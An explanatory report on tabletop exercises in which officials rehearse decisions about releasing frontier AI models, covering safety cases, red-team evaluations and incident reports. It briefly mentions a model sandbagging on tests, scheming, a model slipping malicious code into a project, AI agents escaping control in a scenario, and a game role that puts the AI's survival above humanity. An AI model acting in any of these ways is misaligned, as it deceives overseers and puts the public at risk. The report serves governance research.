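# Tabletop Exercises Simulating Government Decisions on Frontier AI Models

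## The decision a government rehearses

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play assigned roles and decide how to respond to a fictional scenario as it unfolds. Emergency planners and computer security teams have used the format for decades. Since at least 2024, officials in the United States and Europe have also used it to practise decisions about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. They play ministers, security chiefs or regulators, receive evidence about a model that may be dangerous, and decide what the government will do.

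In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new model on Monday. On the Wednesday before, a minister and five colleagues read an eighty-page document in which the company argues that the model cannot seriously help anyone break into a power grid's control systems. They also have a two-page note from a government testing team, which gave the model better software tools and got it through most of the steps the company had recorded as failures. The company replied an hour ago that no customer will have those tools. The minister's scientific adviser thinks this is true today but won't vouch for next spring. The department's lawyer is unsure whether the minister can order a delay. Nobody in the room can settle the technical dispute by Monday, so they will have to decide while it is still open.

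### What the officials have to go on

The eighty-page document is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), written for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can access the model and which safeguards are running. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

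Their sketch of a safety case shows how precise they hope such documents will be. In it, the developer claims that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. To support this, the developer lists abilities the model would need to do that much harm, and presents test results to show that the model has none of them. The developer also states its assumptions, including how much it expects the model to improve over a year of better tools and prompting. It leaves a margin for that improvement and promises a new safety case once the margin is used up. The dispute in the invented scenario is over an assumption of this kind.

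Safety cases come from industries such as petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that a company had thought through the safety of its whole system just because it followed the design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases create false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners rate them as effective. The method is still immature for AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether the approach suits a technology that changes this fast.

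The two-page note reports an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a test of ability, success is stronger evidence than failure. If testers get a model to do something, it can do it, at least with the tools they used. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found how to bring it out. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also raise the possibility that a future model might underperform on purpose, which they call sandbagging. The note therefore deserves more weight than its length suggests, although it does not establish whether real users could put together the same tools.

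Once a model is in use, officials may instead work from an incident report, an account of harm or a near miss that is often incomplete when it first arrives. California and EU law now require some frontier developers to submit these reports, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

### What a government can do

Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe an orderly route to a decision. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker then rules on deployment, which covers public release, access for selected customers and use inside the company. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and rules. An early proposal for regulating these models, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), ties the ruling to the assessed risk. A model with no severe risk needs no extra restrictions. A model that is dangerous only in certain uses needs guardrails against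 those uses. If nobody can confidently reduce a severe risk, the model should stay unreleased and under protection from theft, and the developer should consider deleting it. All of this works well when officials know which of those models they have. The invented minister does not, and has roughly six courses to choose from:

- Allow the release as planned, and accept the company's account of the risk.
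- Allow it with conditions, for instance that the company blocks certain requests and watches for misuse. Somebody then has to check that it does.
- Delay it, usually to run more tests. This helps only if more tests could settle the matter, and the company starts losing money at once.
- Restrict access to chosen users. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the US government would approve access to the company's GPT-5.6 model customer by customer, according to a news report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, quoted in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.
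- Withdraw a model that is already in use. A company can switch off a model on its own servers. It cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep.
- Do nothing, because the government lacks the power to do anything else.

A government's options in an exercise can realistically include doing nothing because it lacks the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. It would therefore lack decision authority, meaning the legal power and recognised responsibility to make the decision and have it carried out. The American executive order of 2026 relies on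 consent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before release.

A person can learn most of this by reading, but it is harder to tell from a statute whether six people with different jobs would agree by Monday on which legal option to take.

### Tabletops, wargames, drills and reviews

*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, distinguishes two levels of tabletop exercise. In the basic kind, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced kind, the facilitator keeps changing the situation with new messages, which exercise designers call injects, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. In both kinds, the players only talk. The definition of a tabletop in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*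 (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) excludes deploying equipment or other resources.

In a typical tabletop the players are all on the same side and the pressure comes from the scenario, whereas a wargame adds an opponent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes wargaming as a process of adversarial challenge in which the players' decisions drive events, usually with an umpire to rule on the results. If the power-grid case were a wargame, a second team might play the company or a foreign intelligence service and try to get round the minister's orders. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such competitive game, Intelligence Rising, in which states and companies race to build advanced AI. The terms are used loosely, though, and RAND, the American policy research organisation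 behind many of the published AI exercises, has called the same two-hour sessions both "games" and "exercises".

A drill is narrower than a tabletop exercise, in which players argue about whether to give an order. People in a drill already have the order and practise carrying it out. FEMA's example is an evacuation, and the equivalent for AI might be reaching a company's duty officer at night and confirming that access to a model can be cut off within the hour.

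In a document review, the reviewer reads a safety case or risk report and checks its argument and evidence, without any role-play. Barrett (2026) reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), and found important weaknesses. A reviewer can stop after judging the argument, but a minister must then decide what instruction to give, if any, and to whom.

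### Why rehearse it

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND runs these sessions. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by one common definition an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They expect its effects to be so large, and so hard to foresee in detail, that the US government will probably make policy mainly in response to particular crises, not in advance. The government can still prepare for those crises. This argument fits a cyberattack better than a product launch, because a launch comes with a date and documents. But officials facing their first contested launch would also have to answer an unfamiliar question under time pressure, so that part of the argument still applies.

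People who run exercises want different things from them, and the differences matter for what anyone can conclude afterwards.

One purpose of these exercises is to train the players. The Ministry of Defence calls training wargames a fitness programme for thinking, and the same could be said of a tabletop, whose main product is a group of officials who have already debated the decision once. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) proposed tabletop exercises about accidents with large AI models for a similar purpose, in the hope that states would learn one another's emergency procedures and so be less likely to misread each other in a real conflict.

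An exercise can also test a plan, normally a playbook that sets out in advance who does what when a given event occurs. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has done this with AI companies. It used the second of its two exercises to try out a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. For many of the situations that interest exercise designers, no plan exists yet. Peter Huang, who took part in a 2025 simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies the group had played through.

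Most of the published AI exercises seem to aim at discovering gaps. Smith and colleagues wanted to know what the players were trying to work out, what capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks they thought somebody ought to write. The Ministry of Defence shows how useful this can be with the example of a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France, which Major General Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had supposed that 42 ships could carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The players had not been looking for a shortage of ships but discovered it when they tried to use them.

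One exercise can serve more than one of these purposes, but the handbook repeats Francis McHugh's 1966 advice to aim a game at a single main objective. The purposes call for different designs. RAND's sessions require no preparation, so that the researchers can repeat a scenario with many different groups and collect a wide range of ideas. That is a sensible way to look for gaps but a poor way to find out whether a particular ministry could carry out its own plan, because such a test needs participants who hold the relevant posts and have read the plan.

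### Which exercises exist

There are now many exercises about advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in October 2025, and RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts its total in the hundreds. G7 finance ministers agreed in October 2026 to hold drills on AI cyberattacks against banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*), but had not set a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies are making "day after" plans of their own.

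Not all of these exercises concern frontier models. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) is for hour-long discussions of an organisation's own use of AI. In one scenario, a grant application turns out to contain inaccurate citations. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day session held with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025, which considered possible futures for AI as a whole.

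Most published exercises that ask officials to act on a particular model or developer begin with an incident or a claim. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which German, Dutch and French officials faced a model that criminals were already exploiting. Smith and colleagues opened with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, officials have to respond to a company's unverified claim.

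Nobody appears to have published an exercise in which officials receive a complete safety case and rule on it. Researchers have sketched safety cases and the process for reviewing them, and RAND and others have a working format for putting officials under pressure, but combining the two is so far only a proposal. One obstacle may be the format, since players who arrive unprepared cannot study eighty pages of technical argument in a two-hour session. Another may be that realistic safety cases for frontier models are still scarce.

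The gap limits how far the existing findings apply. After an attack, everyone at the table agrees that something has to be done and argues about what. Before a release, officials must weigh a disputed argument about harm that may never happen against a company's definite launch date. Officials who act firmly after an attack might well hesitate before a release, and the published exercises give little direct evidence on whether they would.

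A government may have run such an exercise in private. CISA did not disclose the scenario when it held its first AI exercise in June 2024, with more than 50 participants. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) described this as standard practice for tabletops. The scenarios CISA has since posted from the series concern security incidents.

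## How an exercise is built and run

RAND's AI exercises follow its "Day After" method, which dates from the early 1990s, when its researchers were worried about new nuclear powers and wanted to know what officials would do in a crisis that had not happened yet. Their reasons for choosing it over several other methods still explain much of what an AI exercise can reveal and what it is likely to miss.

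### Where the method came from

Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, set out to survey how the people who support American defence policy thought about nuclear proliferation after the Cold War. A literature review would have covered only the few who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more exact than was justified, because the team could not draw a random sample and the answers would have depended on the wording. The team also considered a two-sided game in which some players took the part of a new nuclear power. But each game might have developed differently, making it hard to compare different groups' decisions, and running the game would have distracted the researchers from observing it.

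The exercise was a kind of case study in which groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the president, in a meeting like the one senior officials might hold just before the National Security Council sees the president. Each group first dealt with "the day of" some critical change, such as a hostile state brandishing a nuclear weapon. It then moved to "the day after", when somebody had used one. Finally, it went back months or years to "the day before" and considered what the government could have done to make the crisis less likely or less harmful. At each step the group wrote the president a decision memo. More than 200 people took part, including military officers, congressional staff and journalists.

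By 1995 RAND was using the method to study attacks on computer networks. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe a scenario about a conflict with Iran, which they ran six times in five months and revised as they went along. They invited officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. They thought the method suited a subject that was new and, for policymakers, technically difficult, because players learned the basics while they argued. Frontier models fit that description too. However, teaching officials about a subject also influences their opinions, which is a drawback if the exercise is meant to find out what they think.

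### Two hours, step by step

The organisers begin by deciding what they want to learn. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, which opens with a massive cyberattack, Smith and colleagues were interested in cyberattacks carried out with AI and the loss of control over a powerful AI system. They combined the two because a system that had escaped control would, at least at first, have to act through computer networks. They gave more weight to loss of control because they thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the attention, even though nobody knows what form it would take. These choices meant that players would spend their two hours on an emergency, and that a question such as whether a company should have released the model could come up only in passing.

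RAND wants ten to sixteen players and schedules a session only when it is confident of getting at least ten with varied professional backgrounds. The team first invited people whose current or most recent government office dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies whose work AGI might affect, people whom earlier invitees recommended, and policymakers who had taken an interest in AI on their own. Analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks filled the remaining places, which were the majority. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs. In one run all eleven players had government experience, while in another nine of the twelve were junior analysts and only one had worked in government. Junior analysts may well think of something that no official has considered, but they are poor guides to what a Treasury secretary would accept.

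The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. This role suits the facilitator because a real National Security Advisor would also keep the discussion moving and press people for a recommendation, so the facilitator can do both in character.

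The organisers set that story 12 to 18 months ahead and tell the players to assume that technology and world politics have changed little by then, apart from the changes described in the scenario. The players do not have to prepare. A subject-matter expert briefs them on the crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and information the public would have, and they can ask questions.

In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, the players learn that somebody has attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The facilitator leads them through their goals, their options and the possible consequences. Their fictional staffs have supplied courses of action for them to discuss.

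Turn 2 begins a week later in the story. The expert returns with news that usually makes the situation worse and sometimes just takes it in an unexpected direction. In this scenario, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls and that have begun to take over factories. The change is meant to test the group's earlier plan as well as raise the stakes, because a group that spent turn 1 preparing to retaliate against a foreign state now needs that state's help. Shamir and colleagues explain that in RAND's European exercises, the new information in turn 2 removed the leverage the government had in turn 1. Organisers can then see whether a group's plan depended on a guess, and whether anyone had said so at the time.

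At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players to review their earlier choices. The players now know what was really happening, which makes those choices easier to judge, but they can still say which missing information would have changed their minds.

Some sessions then work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it. RAND calls this step backcasting, and it corresponds to "the day before" in the original method. It can change how players see a proposal. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to be able to shut down infected machines. In two of them, players worked backwards to the idea of fitting shutdown switches in advance, which led them to discuss security and civil rights. Such switches would give whoever controls them power over other people's property even when there is no attack.

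All this has to fit into two hours. If the briefings take twenty minutes in total, a group of twelve has about eight minutes per person for everything else. That is enough time for a player to state a position and defend it once or twice, but not to work through a technical argument. The short format does let RAND run a scenario many times. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions on an engineered virus with 119 participants.

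### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes and sort their findings into key issues (the judgements on which the players' decisions depended), capabilities and playbooks.

A single worry can lead to a key issue, a capability and a playbook. In every Robot Insurgency run, players doubted that the United States could carry out a mass shutdown of connected machines and asked which ones it could switch off individually. Smith and colleagues listed that question as a key issue. They listed targeted shutdown as a capability, noting that it would need the cooperation of manufacturers, some of them abroad. They also listed a playbook for taking vulnerable infrastructure offline without catastrophe for the people who rely on it.

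The notetakers record what the players imply as well as what they state, so some entries rest on an analyst's reading of the conversation. That seems reasonable, since people in a crisis meeting seldom say that they lack a capability, and the gap shows only when someone asks a question that nobody can answer.

The three headings suit RAND's purpose, which is to find work the government could start now, but they are less suited to studying how a decision gets made. None of them covers how long the group took to agree, who gave way, or whether anyone checked that the committee had the power to do what it was recommending. The notetaker may have recorded these things, but they reach the after-action report only if they also count as an issue, a capability or a playbook. The 1993 groups at least left a memo at each step. The AI groups make a recommendation to the president, but the published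 account of Robot Insurgency is organised by theme across the four runs, so it is hard to tell what any one group finally advised.

Smith and colleagues have plans that would make the sessions more like experiments. They may give future players a capability that earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attack, and see whether it helps. They may also give players a finished playbook to criticise. Both would be more informative than collecting another list of requests, because people may ask for a tool in a crisis and then discover that the lack of it was not what held them up.

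### What the organisers can and cannot see

The design of a session largely determines what observers can learn from it. Giving players a list of courses of action, for example, saves time and makes groups easier to compare, which was also why Millot and colleagues gave up two-sided play. But it means that the organisers have already done what may be the hardest part of the job, which is to think of options, check that they are feasible and write them down before the meeting. If a group picks "suspend access to the model for 72 hours" from a list, observers learn that the players prefer it to the alternatives, but not whether anyone in the ministry would have thought of it or known whom to telephone.

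Organisers can find that out by giving the players a blank sheet. But players may then order things that no government could carry out, and the facilitator has to decide on the spot what happens next. Results from different groups also become harder to compare. A sensible compromise might be to hand out the list after the first twenty minutes, though that is a large share of a two-hour session.

RAND also asks only for light role-play. Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their assigned post, but they are not bound by them and need not imitate anyone who has held it. A former diplomat playing the commerce secretary can therefore contribute what she knows about sanctions, or agree to delay a product launch because she personally thinks it wise, even if a real commerce secretary might have argued for the company. Stricter role-play would bring out more of the conflict between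 departments, which may be what slows a government down, but it requires players who can act the part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran a different exercise called Intelligence Rising for years, found that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The quality of the acting can also affect the result, since they saw races between the powers end in negotiation more often when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically.

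Organisers need to decide whether an exercise will use existing legal powers or invented ones. In RAND's sessions, the realities of the current year, presumably including the law, apply unless the scenario changes them. But the players are advising a president and do not have to sign an order, so they can leave doubts about a legal power for the lawyers to sort out afterwards. In the power-grid case, an organiser who wants to know whether the minister can delay the release should leave the law as it is and include the department's lawyer in the exercise. An organiser who wants to know whether ministers would use a power to delay if they had one can add that power to the briefing in one sentence. This second exercise would not show that the government is ready, because it assumes a power that ministers may not have.

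Organisers can apply time pressure in more than one way. RAND's players have two hours, but events in the scenario pause while they talk. An organiser could instead have the company release its model at four o'clock, whatever stage the discussion has reached. A group that hadn't decided by then would find that it had, in effect, allowed the release, and observers would see who noticed this in time. They would probably hear fewer of the reasons behind people's positions, because hurried people explain themselves less. A tight deadline can also make officials look more helpless than they are. A real minister with five days would send the lawyer away to read the statute and ask the testing team to repeat its most worrying result.

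Having an expert in the room keeps a group from wasting time on a misunderstanding about how AI works, and RAND deliberately mixes policymakers who know the technology with others who don't. But an expert who briefs people on a fictional crisis has an advantage over any real adviser, because somebody has already decided what is true in the story. If a player asks whether the model could have done this without special tools, the expert can look up the answer or make one up, and it will be correct. The minister's scientific adviser in the power-grid case can't settle questions that way. To rehearse that situation, an organiser could seat two experts who disagree and tell neither of them who is right. The players would then have to make a decision with the technical question still open, a part of the job they don't practise when an expert can answer it for them.

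### Other formats, and how near they come to a ruling

Of these exercises, the scenario day held by Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI focused least on a decision about a model. About 30 people met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They received a background paper in advance and spent the day discussing five scenarios for the world in 2030. The organisers built these from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. The scenarios ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

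Participants had a full day and some reading, which allowed broader thinking than RAND's two hours, and they produced a set of policy recommendations. One is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has found the global risk tolerable. The same recommendation calls for capability thresholds above which a developer would need authorisation. The participants thus recommended that governments make rulings on frontier AI, but the format gave them no chance to try making one.

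Intelligence Rising is far more elaborate. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed it from a free-form role-play that they first tried in 2017. A game for four to twelve players typically lasts about four hours, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped create it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual line-up as four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

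In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. It can keep either choice secret. Teams choose without knowing what the others have done, and the facilitator then works out the consequences using dice and scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The limit of two actions represents a government's limited attention. A team playing the United States may want an AI safety law, a chip subsidy and a treaty, but it has to leave one for later.

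Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. They report that government policy was usually slow and more often reactive than proactive, and that companies' progress outpaced it in most games. This result is partly a product of the rules, because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The games still show that players seldom avoided this outcome, although many of them knew a good deal about AI.

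They also observed that in some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early on, and then their attention drifted to other goals. The rules had less influence on this result, since nothing in the published description of the game requires a team to lose interest. Players also rarely prioritized audits of the companies, even though companies often broke their promises in secret.

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, mainly university and training courses, student groups, think tanks and charities, and AI companies. The breakdown has no category for government bodies, although three games come under "other". The games are therefore better evidence of how well-informed outsiders imagine a government behaving than of how officials behave. The findings come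 from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. They acknowledge these biases.

Government teams in Intelligence Rising can regulate a company, partner with it, nationalise it or attack it, but no rule requires them to approve or refuse a particular system. When a team reaches the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe. Players can improve their chances by investing in safety research, but they never have to read and judge evidence about the system.

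The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, runs a game in which one player acts as the AI system. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played that role and describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat around a table, playing roles that included a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice determined the values of Adler's character, which was to choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted.

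The game contains a correct answer, which makes it useful for studying how people judge a model. If the organisers keep the roll from the other players, they can compare what those players believed about the system with what was true of it. RAND's discussions don't allow this comparison. However, Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's. The game also fixes the speed of progress in advance, so it cannot test whether that forecast is right. The president may well have to decide whether to trust a system, but that decision arises from the course of play, and a president who is busy with China can put it off.

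The Institute for Security and Technology simulated a possible loss of control at an AI company on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. The players first heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, or foreign powers such as China. As the scenario unfolded, new reports added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Dividing the players by agency exposed conflicting priorities and gaps in what each agency knew, which a single committee with one shared briefing might have missed. The teams had to judge whether the intelligence about the incident was sound and what response would be proportionate, but they could do both well without deciding whether anyone should be allowed to use the model.

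RAND's format calls for a recommendation from the players in each turn, but the subject depends on the scenario. The European version comes closest to a decision about a model, because its cabinet had to consider a particular one, although criminals were already using it. To simulate a decision before release, an organiser could keep the committee, the facilitator and the two turns, and replace the crisis with the company's launch date. Turn 1 could present the company's safety case, and turn 2 the government testers' note. The organiser would probably have to drop the rule that nobody prepares.

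## The evidence given to the players

Before players can rehearse a release decision, an organiser has to write the papers they will argue about. The closest thing to a published set is a trial in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It concerns RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent to write its product code. The researchers worked through a safety case in role and found that doing so changed the decision and the system as well as the argument. However, the decision was a company's rather than a government's. The researchers also devised tests of whether a decision-maker had understood the case, but have not yet tried them on anybody.

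An organiser who wants ministers to take part would have to adapt research on safety cases, model testing and incident reports. A sensible set of evidence might contain a safety case with a weak assumption, two evaluations with conflicting results, and an incident report that turns out to be partly wrong. These are difficult in different ways, so a sceptical group may question the safety case closely but keep believing the first version of the incident report.

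### A safety case with a weak assumption

For a two-hour session, the organiser could shorten the safety case to two pages while keeping all its parts. In the power-grid case, the first page could repeat the company's claim that the model is no serious help in a break-in. The evidence shows only that the model failed when limited to the tools the company gives its customers. The broader claim therefore depends on a listed assumption that customers will have no other tools for a year. On the second page, under business plans, the company mentions that it will open the model to outside toolmakers in March.

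Neither line looks alarming alone, but a careful reader can see that they conflict without technical training. If only a specialist could find the weakness, the exercise would mostly test whether a specialist was present. The mismatch is also realistic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that a general claim about severe harm in a Google DeepMind safety case rested on reasoning about one internal use.

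Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for anything that could undermine an argument that a system is safe, and they can write it as a clause beginning with "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can fly safely in current winds, unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Players can complete a similar sentence, such as "The model cannot help anyone break into the grid, unless...". If everyone first does this in writing, the organiser can see who noticed the problem before hearing from the most confident player.

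For each defeater, Gohar and colleagues would record who raised it and why, which part of the system it affects, and what would resolve it. They would also keep rejected defeaters. In an exercise, these may be the most useful entries because they show whether someone spotted the weak assumption and colleagues persuaded them to drop the challenge.

The players can accept the safety case, send it back, or accept it for a narrower use than the company asked for, an option they may overlook. Barrett and colleagues point out that safety cases rely on simplifications that are not literally true but may be true enough for the decision. The assumption about tools might be true enough if the company sells only to ten utilities until March, but clearly not for a public release. So the players should ask which assumptions have to stay true after the release, and who would notice if one stopped being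 true.

An organiser can make the task harder by making the document more persuasive. Barrett and colleagues list signs that a case is coherent only because its writers left things out, such as missing awkward facts or an argument that works only because the system is defined very narrowly. The organiser could put an engineer's dissent in a footnote and see whether any player mentions it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They also object to the argument that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the case. A player could reasonably ask what the company did during training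 to keep this ability out of the model. The company's representative may have no answer if its whole case consists of test results.

Before the group decides, the facilitator can ask two questions from Barrett and colleagues: is there any part of the evidence that you don't understand, and does your decision depend on it? A minister doesn't need to know how the testers scored each run if only the total matters to her. But if her decision depends on the assumption about tools and she can't explain it, she should hold off until she has an explanation or a good reason to trust someone else's.

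### Two evaluations that disagree

Players given two conflicting test reports will learn more if both testing teams did good work and got different answers for a reason that somebody could discover. Making one team incompetent is an easy way to create a conflict, but then the players only have to spot the bad report.

Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave and report the share of attacks that succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that two such rates are comparable only if both teams set out to measure the same thing and measured it accurately. In medicine, a new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind are common in red-teaming.

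An organiser can choose among several causes for the disagreement. The government's team may have used better tools. The teams may count differently, so that one tries each attack once while the other tries it eight times and records a success if any attempt works. Or they may disagree about what counts as a success. Testers often leave that judgement to automated judges, which make many mistakes. The best combination of judges tried in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes a simple check, which is to give the same responses to two judges and see how often they disagree.

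The players have to decide whether to act before anyone has explained why the two teams' results differ. A good question for both teams is how likely they would have been to find the flaw if the model had it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same attack on a model they know has the ability and report how often they succeed. The players also need to know how often the attack works on an acceptably safe model. If it works 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 85% on a safe one, a single failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

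According to Kaur, developers routinely build models for this kind of check but almost never publish the success rate. An organiser could therefore leave that rate out of the briefing and have the expert give it only if a player asks. Other gaps would also be realistic, since Kaur found only one harm rate in nine public disclosures by developers that had both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

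### An incident report that changes

Companies may have only days to file a first incident report. On the European Commission's template, they initially state what went wrong and the probable cause, and leave the root causes for the final report (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) followed a similar order after a model it was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real software project in July 2026. It first published an account of what had happened and how it was responding, then followed up in October with an investigation into why the model had done it.

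An organiser can write such a report in two versions. In the first, an engineer at a grid operator reports that an account in the company's early-access trial has reached a substation's control network. Sidhu and colleagues mention marking dates as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would work for every other fact. In this report, the time of the login is known, the number of substations (three) is estimated, and whether a person told the model to reach the network is unknown.

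In turn 2 the operator corrects the report, saying that only one substation was involved and that the network was a copy used for training staff. But the account had been active for three weeks before the engineer noticed it. The damage now looks smaller and the monitoring failure looks worse, so the players can't dismiss the incident as a false alarm. Players who know RAND's sessions may expect turn 2 to make things worse, so a mixed correction is harder to anticipate. It's also plausible that a person would notice the account before the company's software did. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

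Using information that may be wrong, the players must decide whether to suspend the trial and, later, whether to lift the suspension. Before acting, they should ask which facts, if false, would change their decision, and how they would reverse the suspension. When a correction arrives, observers can watch whether anyone passes it on to the people who acted on the original information.

At least one player should have the company's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases contain only what people publish or volunteer, while a developer has its own logs and a regulator may be able to demand the relevant information. If only the player representing the company has the logs, the others will have to ask for them.

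Buhl and colleagues suggest that an incident team could reread the safety case to see whether the existing safeguards are good enough. The players will still have the safety case from turn 1. If the company promised in that document to catch misuse within an hour, taking three weeks damages its whole argument, whatever happened at the substation.

### A constructed example

The following example and its numbers are invented. In the power-grid case, a team of company testers and a team of government testers each attack the model's safeguards. They count a run as a success if the model completes a break-in on a simulated control system. The company's team succeeds in none of its 60 runs, and the government's team succeeds in three of its 40.

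The company saw no successful attacks in 60 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at 4.9%. If attacks worked that often, the company would still have a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of runs, gives a bound of 5%. The government's rate is 7.5%, but with so few runs the exact 95% interval is about 1.6% to 20.4%. A true rate of 3% would be compatible with both results.

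Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether two small samples differ. If both teams faced the same success rate and three of the 100 runs succeeded, the chance that all three would be among the government's 40 is 9,880 in 161,700, or about 0.06. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when this number, the p-value, is below 0.05, so the difference between the tests narrowly falls short of significance. Some players may take 0.06 to mean that the flaw has a 94% chance of being real, and others that it has a 6% chance. Both readings are wrong, because the calculation assumes that the tests do not differ.

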